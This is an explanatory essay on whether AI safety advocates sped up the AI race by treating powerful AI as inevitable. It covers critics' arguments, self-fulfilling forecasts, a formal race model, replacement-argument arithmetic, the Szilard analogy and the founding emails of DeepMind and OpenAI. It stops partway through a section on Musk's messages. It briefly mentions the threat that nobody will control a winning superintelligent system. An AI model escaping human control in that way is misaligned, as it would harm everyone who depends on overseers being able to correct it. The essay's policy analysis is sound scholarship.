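# Did AI safety advocates speed up the AI race by treating powerful AI as inevitable?

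## What the charge against AI safety advocates says

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The *AI safety community* is made up of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. It grew largely out of two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who set up the discussion site LessWrong in about 2009. Effective altruism emerged around the same time. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the worry about AI to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the worry is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds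 people at most intellectual work.

Some members of the community also founded, financed or joined *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, collected many such cases in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Shane Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Dario Amodei, whom Torres counts as an effective altruist, left OpenAI to co-found its competitor Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given tens of millions of dollars to the two movements and invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The overlap seems to have grown since. *Have we already lost?*, a LessWrong post, puts Anthropic's share of safety talent in 2026 at more than half when stronger researchers count for more,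 but this figure is only its author's impression.

Many people in the industry never shared the safety community's worry. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described Andreessen, a venture capitalist, as furious at the "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Accelerationists believe that AGI will cure diseases and bring abundance, that more people will die if it is delayed, and that AI companies still have too little money. They want AI to speed up, whereas the safety community is accused of helping to bring about what it feared. Chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI are harder to place, since they have called AI a mortal danger while building it. Their warnings may be sincere or may be promotion, and critics who attribute everything Altman has said to the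 safety community are blaming it for another group's conduct.

### Three claims that are easily confused

Someone who calls powerful AI inevitable may mean that it will arrive, that it will arrive soon, or that nobody can stop or slow it. People who believe AGI will arrive within a few years have *short timelines*. The *inevitability premise* is the claim that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one person, company or country does.

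Predicting what people will do is different from claiming that they can't do otherwise. A doctor may expect a patient to keep smoking and be ill within five years, yet still think the patient could quit. Yudkowsky's position is roughly similar. He expects AGI soon enough to kill people now alive, but in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down the large computer farms that train AI and to enforce the ban by treaty, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. That demand would be pointless if he thought nobody could stop the technology. So a safety advocate's statement that AGI is near does not, by itself, show that the advocate treated it as inevitable.

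The words "any one" in the premise also matter, because one company that abstains may achieve nothing, while an agreement among all of them might achieve a lot. Two people could accept the premise, and one might try to build AGI first while the other campaigned for a treaty. The person trying to build it relies on the *replacement argument* that "if we do not build it, someone less careful will". To give up on the treaty as well, he would need the stronger belief that even joint action must fail.

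In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher in the safety community, disputes that stronger belief. She describes a common assumption that technology is a path the world must follow, and answers that people hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, all the time for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples are enough to refute a general law of technological inevitability, but they don't establish whether the same pressures would work on AI. Grace says she has no strong view on which attempts to slow AI would be worth making.

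### The charge and the people who make it

Critics make two versions of the charge. One is that the AI safety community's message brought more people, money and urgency to AI development. The other is that it discouraged attempts to slow development down. Either could be true without the other, because a warning that never mentioned inevitability could still have attracted an investor, and a message that slowing down was hopeless could have discouraged a campaigner without affecting investment. In both versions, the feared result is a *race*, in which developers or states speed up, or cut safety work, because they fear that a rival will get there first.

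Torres gives the bluntest version of the first form. In the Salon essay, Torres argues that the doomers have done more to accelerate AGI than the accelerationists have, by founding and funding companies and by popularizing the idea of AGI through books, websites and conferences. Torres notes that DeepMind's founders spoke at Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit in 2010 and found their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with easing DeepMind's connection to Thiel. Torres also cites a February 2023 post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Torres explains the doomers' motive by the replacement argument that someone will build AGI eventually, so it might as well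 be them, which Torres says many doomers believe. Torres even calls it plausible that there would be no AGI race today without the doomers.

The evidence of influence is considerable, but little of it concerns inevitability. One conference put two founders in touch with an investor, but it would have done so even if every speaker had thought AI was easy to stop. Altman's post is weak evidence because he was needling a man who had been attacking his company, and Torres grants that Altman was partly trolling.

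James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, directs his criticism more at company executives, and treats the safety community as the source of their ideas and some of their staff. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his essay in the magazine *Noema*, describes what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments hold off on regulation so as not to handicap their national champions. Other approaches to AI then lack resources, and the prediction comes true because it attracted those resources. This is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, a prediction that comes true, or comes true sooner, because people act on it.

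O'Sullivan extends the argument to states. If officials believe that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world permanently, restraint begins to look unpatriotic. Strategists call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. Scholars of international relations call the political move *securitisation*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. O'Sullivan's essay combines both forms of the charge, since the same story about AGI attracts investment and rules out a pause. He offers Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI as an example, though the hope of profit from useful software would also explain it.

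Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the charge from inside the field in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He argues that researchers in alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, played a major part in making AI more capable at all three leading companies. One of his cases is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022 and that brought many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo does not clearly remember how the team defended the launch on safety grounds, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they did not. He says that "someone else" was most likely also researchers with safety motives, who were defending their own work in the same way. If he is right, the argument had become circular, because each group cited the others as the reason its own restraint would be useless.

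Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* uses "jumping down the slippery slope" to mean treating an outcome as so inevitable that one's own contribution hardly matters, and so becoming a significant force behind it. He sees the same habit in current policy thinking. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a LessWrong reply to him, quotes his complaint that AI 2040, a scenario for managing advanced AI, takes an eventual race between the United States and China as given and so makes the alternative look naive. The reply counters that the nuclear arms race is a poor precedent for trusting rivals to hold back. Ngo's conclusion is narrower than Torres's. He is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who bring about the opposite of their stated aims, a pattern he calls pessimization, should not hold great power.

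Grace makes the second form of the charge. Her impression in 2022 was that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI, and she pictures them as willing to design a benevolent machine god but too modest to try coordinating a lot of people. She qualifies this by saying that not actively speeding AI up was a popular principle, and that she has only one person's view of a large community. Some of the reasons she heard for leaving AI's pace alone did rest on inevitability, such as that slowing down was futile or that less careful people would get there first. But people also valued their friendships with researchers at the AI companies, thought that fast progress now would make later progress smoother, or hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AGI might bring, so some of the reluctance would have remained even if nobody had claimed that powerful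 AI was inevitable.

Members of the community have answered these criticisms in several ways. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective agreed that he and others had fallen into the pattern too often, but asked whether they should therefore stop talking publicly about superintelligence altogether. A commenter on *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, an earlier LessWrong thread about whether talk of doom feeds AI development, argued more strongly that nobody can get a danger dealt with without describing it, and that some listeners will always see a business opportunity in the description. This is a good defence of warning people, but a much weaker one of founding or financing the companies. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues instead that Ngo's concept adds little and that activists who end up far from their goals have mostly just failed in the usual ways.

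### Five links in the causal chain

The charge is a claim about cause and effect, and it holds only if all of the following are true:

1. People in the AI safety community believed the inevitability premise, and did not merely think AGI possible or near.
2. They stated it to people with money or authority, directly or in public.
3. Funders or officials acted on it. In the second form of the charge the act may be an omission, such as a regulation that nobody proposed.
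4. Their action sped up the race or widened it to more contestants.
5. This would not have happened otherwise, or not so soon.

Letters, posts and company documents can largely settle links 1 and 2. Link 3 is harder, because an investor may quote a prediction about AI but invest for the revenue. Link 4 needs some measure of speed. Link 5 concerns the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if one thing, such as the founding of a company, had been different, and nobody can observe that.

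A chain of this kind is weaker than it seems when read in order. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of being sound, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. These figures are invented, and the real links are surely unequal, but a critic who has documented the early links very well may still have most of the case left to prove.

Link 5 also has stronger and weaker versions. At the boldest, Torres claims that there would be no race at all without the doomers, but elsewhere in the Salon essay says only that DeepMind might have started later. If the race would have begun two years later without them, only the weaker claim is true. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj, a long-standing effective altruist, admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, but doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training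 large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Several commenters in the *toxoplasma* thread reply that the prospect of profit would have attracted the money eventually.

### Outline of events, 2010–2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with $1.85 million from Thiel, and Tallinn invested in 2011. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Altman told Musk by email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and in 2015 he founded OpenAI with Musk and others. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its $124 million first major funding round. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Grace published her essay that December. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute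 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best released model. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In 2024 Torres published the Salon essay, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series forecasting AGI by about 2027. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a new model in January 2025. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* recounts that in 2026 Anthropic went back on an earlier commitment about dangerous models. Ngo published his retrospective the same year. By the middle of that year, according to henryaj, the leaders of nearly every frontier developer were calling for a slowdown or pause.

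## How believing a technology is coming can bring it sooner

O'Sullivan's argument that talk of AGI attracts the resources that produce AGI rests on an older idea, which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. The essay begins with an invented bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour that it is insolvent sends worried depositors to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, and the queues alarm more depositors, so by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever anybody predicts about it.

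In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes behaviour that makes it come true. Critics who say AI forecasts are self-fulfilling therefore have to show that the forecasts were false at first. If AGI was going to arrive on the predicted date anyway, the people who predicted it were simply right. Merton also notes that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof that he was right from the beginning. Someone who said in 2015 that powerful AI was coming can point to today's models as vindication, but the models are equally consistent with a critic's reply that the forecast helped to pay for them.

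In another of Merton's examples, which is closer to the case of AI, two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow. The expectation of war then helps to cause it, even if neither nation wants it.

Both examples apply only partly to technology. Depositors can ruin a bank just by withdrawing their money, but belief can't make an impossible machine possible. It can attract money, staff and equipment, which help only if the technical problem has a solution. A forecast can therefore bring forward the date of a feasible technology, and most critics of the safety community need only this weaker effect for their argument.

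In the 1990s, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described how researchers' promises turn into requirements. Researchers promise a result to win support, funders and competitors plan around the promise, and the researchers then have to deliver it. In a 2006 review of research on expectations, Mads Borup, van Lente and others treated expectations as part of how innovation works, because they attract investment, make a project legitimate and help people decide which roles to prepare for. A chipmaker that expects larger AI models, for example, builds the factories that make larger models affordable. But disappointed expectations also drive money away, so a forecast made too early can delay a technology. Funding for AI research collapsed this way in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

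### Attention hazards

Spreading true information can also cause harm, and Bostrom catalogued the ways in *Information Hazards* (2011), three years before he published *Superintelligence*. One of them is the *attention hazard*, in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless options, and defenders who talk mostly about viral weapons show him where to look.

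The same reasoning applies to AI, though the listener is usually an investor or an engineer with no wish to harm anyone. Someone who hears a lecture on how AGI could transform or destroy the world also learns that some serious people think AGI is feasible and enormously powerful. On this account, even an accurate warning can speed up AGI development.

A warning adds less attention when its subject already has a lot. In 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously, a conference about it could bring it to the notice of people who would otherwise have missed it. After ChatGPT, it would have been hard to find an investor who hadn't noticed. Bostrom also describes an *idea hazard*, where the general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the details, and he remarks that merely showing something is possible can help others repeat it. By that reasoning, a chatbot that anyone could try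 was a far stronger advertisement for the technology than a warning about it.

Bostrom does not recommend silence. He observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary infers that anything worth hiding must be valuable. He concedes that efforts to think about extinction risks might do more harm than good, but says "one likes to believe" that on balance they help. He gives no estimate to support this.

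*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the narrative of an AI race and an actual race as separate sources of danger. These dangers include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and the paper looks for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. It also accepts that the rhetoric partly described real events, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise warns that the arms-race narrative "introduces significant new risks". It opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that the leading nation in AI will "become the ruler of the world", an idea he probably did not need the AI safety community to give him. Effective altruists knew about the problem too. The *AI race* entry in the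 EA Forum's online reference work says that public talk of a winner-take-all contest may itself be hazardous, because it is likely to hinder cooperation and worsen conflict.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to explain why a developer who is afraid of AI would take more risks with it. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the model comes from the safety community itself.

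In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

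Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up. If it holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. It is indifferent between the two when

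*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader settles at *s* = Δ/*e*, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. If its lead Δ is at least *e*, the leader settles at complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, it chooses safety of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to catch up, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.05. It expects the same payoff from holding back, so it has no reason to try. If enmity falls to 0.4 and both teams' capabilities stay the same, the leader chooses safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

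Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team's safety is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and μ is the top of the range from which each team's capability is drawn, so a high μ means that skill matters more than recklessness. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the risks are 67% and 83%. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

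Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows how far along anyone is, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. The effect of partial knowledge depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anything, 67% if everybody knows everything and 78% if each team knows only about itself. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about states in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that much of the danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments may miscalculate. Both conclusions can be right, because Kreps is concerned with strategic stability between states, while Armstrong and colleagues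 are concerned with accidents caused by haste.

### What a warning could change in the model

Any link between the variables in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the message of safety advocates is an interpretation, because the model does not include speeches or essays. The number of teams is the easiest variable to connect, because a warning that also advertises AGI may bring in new competitors. A rich newcomer may also shrink the leader's lead. If enmity is 0.4 and the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, safety drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Safety advocates often ask companies to publish tests of what their AI systems can do, and in Armstrong's model such knowledge increases the risk. But the model leaves out regulators and voters, the people advocates most want to see the tests.

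Enmity measures how much a team would lose if a rival succeeded, as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. Different parts of the same warning can push it in opposite directions. Suppose a company values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 60 and a disaster at 0 (all invented figures). Its enmity is 40/100, or 0.4. If somebody then persuades the company that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world for ever, and it lowers the value it puts on a rival's success to 20, enmity doubles to 0.8. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

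Suppose instead that the company hears only that a disaster would mean human extinction, and it revalues disaster at −100. The gap between its own success and a disaster is now 200, so enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can choose complete safety. If the company believes both messages, enmity returns to its original 0.4. In this model, fear of extinction alone makes a competitor more willing to let somebody else win, while fear of a rival's permanent domination makes it less willing. A critic who blames "doom" for the race should therefore say which message the developers took in.

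The model is of little use for judging whether a warning could start a race, because it already treats powerful AI as inevitable. It assumes that some team always wins and that no team can decline to play or agree with the others to stop. It also doesn't represent time, so it can't show AI arriving sooner. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a later paper on arms competition, objects that models of this type are static and have a known endpoint, whereas the length of a real contest is uncertain and depends on what the contestants do. In a static model, the prospect of later retaliation can't deter anyone from cheating. People do seem to behave somewhat as the model assumes, since in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) the participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

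### The replacement argument in numbers

The replacement argument is about whether to enter the race at all, a decision that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. A simple calculation, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much the argument depends on the premise that powerful AI is inevitable.

Suppose a careless company is trying to build AGI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it succeeds. A more careful company could build it with a 10% risk and is deciding whether to enter the race, where it would have a 30% chance of finishing first. Assume first that AGI is certain to arrive whether or not the careful company enters. The risk is then 20% if it stays out and 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17% if it enters. Entering lowers the risk by three percentage points, so the founders can reasonably say they have made the world safer.

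Now suppose there is only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive if the careful company stayed out, and that its entry makes AGI certain. Staying out carries a risk of 0.8 × 20% = 16%, while entering still carries 17%. Entry now increases the risk, even though the company is as careful as before and just as likely to win. On these numbers, a founder should enter only if he is more than 85% sure that AGI will come without him.

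Entry may also make every company hurry. If the extra competition adds two percentage points to each company's risk, the risk with entry rises from 17% to 19%.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it enters | Risk if it enters and adds haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is certain either way | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| AGI is 80% likely without it, certain with it | 16% | 17% | 19% |

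With this much haste, the founder has to be more than 95% sure that AGI would come anyway for entry to do more good than harm. If haste adds more than three points, entry does harm even if AGI is certain to come.

An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader who accelerates often helps competitors catch up. Bostrom similarly argued in 2011 that if a country can keep only about one generation of weapons technology secret, inventing new generations faster will not lengthen its lead and will only bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. He thought that a country already far superior in conventional arms might be wrong to rush to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could.

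Defenders of entry can change the numbers too. The careless company might follow the careful one's example. If it copied enough methods to cut its own risk from 20% to 18%, the risk with entry and no haste would be 15.6%, slightly better than staying out even if AGI were only 80% likely. Defenders can also object that in most of the 20% of cases where AGI does not arrive, it arrives later. If it came ten years later with a 10% risk, because researchers had used the time well, staying out would carry a total risk of 18%, and entry at 17% would again look better. The calculation also leaves out any good a successful AGI might do.

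A harder problem appears when there are two careful companies. Give each of them a 15% chance of winning, and suppose that the entry of either one is enough to make AGI certain. If both stay out, the risk is 16%, as before. If one enters, it is 18.5%, and if both enter, it is 17%. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects of the other:

- A company that expects the other to stay out should stay out as well, because entering would raise the risk from 16% to 18.5%.
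- A company that expects the other to enter should enter too, because that lowers the risk from 18.5% to 17%.

If each company believes the other is coming, both enter, both turn out to have been right, and the risk is higher than if neither had entered. This is a case of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy that requires neither panic nor greed. The founders reason correctly about their own choice, and the remedy is for the two companies to talk before they decide. Ngo suspected that the same thing happened among the teams behind the early chatbots.

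### Leo Szilard and the German bomb

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard faced a decision like this in 1939. He had realised in London in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on an enormous scale, and he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing on chain reactions, because German scientists would read their papers. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

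That summer Szilard turned from secrecy to advocacy. He helped write the letter, dated 2 August 1939, in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type were conceivable and that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. At first the letter led only to a committee and a few thousand dollars. The full Manhattan Project followed in 1942, after a British study concluded that a bomb was practicable. But the fear that Szilard expressed lasted, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) attributes the American decision on the bomb partly to the belief that Nazi Germany was developing its own.

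The German programme turned out to be far behind. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The scientists who continued never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators learned most of this in late 1944 from papers they captured in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned when he heard that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone else did. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then Szilard was petitioning the president not to use it on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms.

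Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew in 1939, even though Germany later dropped out of the race. German scientists had discovered fission, the country had some of the world's best physicists and a supply of uranium, and underestimating it might have given Hitler the only bomb. The stronger criticism concerns the months after Strasbourg, when the original reason for the project had gone but it still had a huge staff, a budget and another enemy to use the bomb on. If AI is similar, belief in a dangerous rival could start a programme that then continues without that belief. The comparison is loose, because a government at war ran the Manhattan Project in secret, whereas private companies build AI largely in the hope of profit.

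American experts repeated the error in the late 1950s, with less excuse. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes how, during the supposed "missile gap", they were convinced that they were in another desperate race, this time with the Soviet Union. The article calls such episodes "mistaken sprints". It accepts that some sprints are justified, but recommends better intelligence about rivals' capabilities and intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States may be close to such a mistake now, because China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

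### When a forecast prompts restraint

Merton mentions in a footnote that some prophecies are "suicidal", meaning that people hear them and change their behaviour, which prevents the predicted outcome. Most warnings are meant to work this way. Someone who says that AI will cause a catastrophe hopes to be wrong, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause was an attempt to make that prediction fail.

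The belief that AGI would confer overwhelming power can also lead to restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They reply that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect the dangers, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. Once a government takes this into account, racing may no longer be its best choice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further by arguing from their opponents' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war before its rival wins. Racing also increases the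 risk that nobody will control the winning system. They conclude that anyone who believes the usual case for racing should be afraid to race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes a simpler argument, doubting that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

In theory, then, the same forecast can speed AI up or slow it down. One official who reads that AGI is near and could kill everyone might ask for a treaty, while another might ask for a larger budget to build it first. The models show that the harm critics allege is possible and roughly what would cause it, but they can't show that it happened. Whether it did depends on what particular people believed when they founded or financed the companies, and some of them wrote down their reasons at the time.

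## What the founding records of DeepMind and OpenAI show

Most of the evidence about DeepMind's start in 2010 comes from interviews that founders and investors gave years later, once they knew how things had turned out. OpenAI's founders argued by email, and many of their messages became public after Musk sued Altman and the company in 2024. The emails are better evidence of what people thought at the time, but both sides in the lawsuit helped choose which ones became public.

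### DeepMind's first investors

Before Yudkowsky began warning of AI doom, he wanted to speed up "the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and changes the world beyond prediction, according to Hagey. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, later turned to "friendly AI", the problem of making such a machine benevolent. Hagey credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and shaping Thiel's early investments in AI. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby gives a similar account in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 history of DeepMind. According to a Substack *Book Review*'s retelling, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

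Two biographers support the account of the introduction, but neither shows that a belief in inevitability led Thiel to invest. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was such a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. These reasons suggest that he was not acting on a belief that somebody would build powerful AI regardless.

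Tallinn, by contrast, backed DeepMind and joined its board because he thought AI was a threat. He had been sceptical about the danger until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He described his approach by saying, "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

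This is the replacement argument applied to money. It works if a company has more offers than it can accept, because money from a careful investor then takes the place of money from a careless one. If the company is short of money, the careful investor just helps it do more. DeepMind seems to have been short of money. In the LessWrong reviewer's account, it gradually ran into funding constraints, and Hassabis, who disliked fundraising, sold it to Google in 2014 mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. But Tallinn's own money can't have made much difference either way. *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a LessWrong comment evidently by Tallinn, corrects the claim in its title. His fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. By 2023 he was telling Semafor that his plan to steer the industry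 by investing in it had failed.

A warning from DeepMind's Hassabis had a larger effect on Musk. The two met at a conference in 2012, and Musk later told Hassabis that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. *The control key* (2023) recounts that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk invested in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Musk also tried to buy it early in 2014. After DeepMind turned him down, he came to see Hassabis as a danger.

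Hassabis had hoped that the best scientists would build AGI together in one careful project. Instead, his warning about the danger of AI helped to alarm Musk, who would later help to fund DeepMind's rival, OpenAI. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard, but the danger was enough to alarm Musk, and there is no sign that Hassabis told him AI was unstoppable.

### Altman's question to Musk

On 25 May 2015, Altman, then president of the startup investment firm Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails'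 *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's message from the court record.

This document is the critics' strongest evidence from these years. In it, Altman doubts that humanity as a whole could stop developing powerful AI, which is the strongest form of the inevitability premise, and he tells a billionaire this while proposing a new project. That shows the first two links of the causal chain, at least for Altman.

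His reasoning has gaps, though. If nobody can stop AI, staying out won't prevent it, but that doesn't mean starting a new project will help. Altman also had to assume that the project could beat Google, that it would be safer, and that it wouldn't make everybody hurry. He doesn't argue for any of these assumptions or say what was wrong with Google. The last assumption matters most, because a project that speeds up the race enough is harmful even if AGI is certain to come.

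It is also unclear where Altman got the premise that powerful AI was inevitable. He had certainly read some of the safety community's work. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His alarm plausibly came from that reading. But many people in Silicon Valley believe that nobody can stop a technology, and he could have picked up that belief from them instead.

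*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation made for LessWrong readers, includes the plan he sent a month later, on 24 June 2015. The mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people, and proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who finances much of effective altruism.

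In the same message, Altman discussed a letter about regulation that he meant to publish. He thought it best to release it once the project was under way, when he suspected more people would support it. Musk answered, "Agree on all". This exchange bears on the second form of the charge, that belief in inevitability discouraged attempts to slow AI down. Altman still wanted regulation, and in May he had said that the project would "aggressively support" it. But he put building first and asking for rules second, an order that makes sense mainly to someone who thinks that rules can't prevent the technology.

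### The contest with DeepMind

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had told Musk that he wanted it to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to shift attention towards humanity winning rather than any one company. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers and asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers had offers of $175,000. They got another $100,000 the day after the launch, and Brockman asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

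So OpenAI's entry raised researchers' pay almost at once, but bidding for them had already begun. Brockman's notes from February 2016 record that Facebook had verbally offered one of his colleagues about $1.25 million a year.

Musk's messages from that month show how he thought about the rival:

- He guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a true thinking machine might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%.
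- He thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency".
- He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

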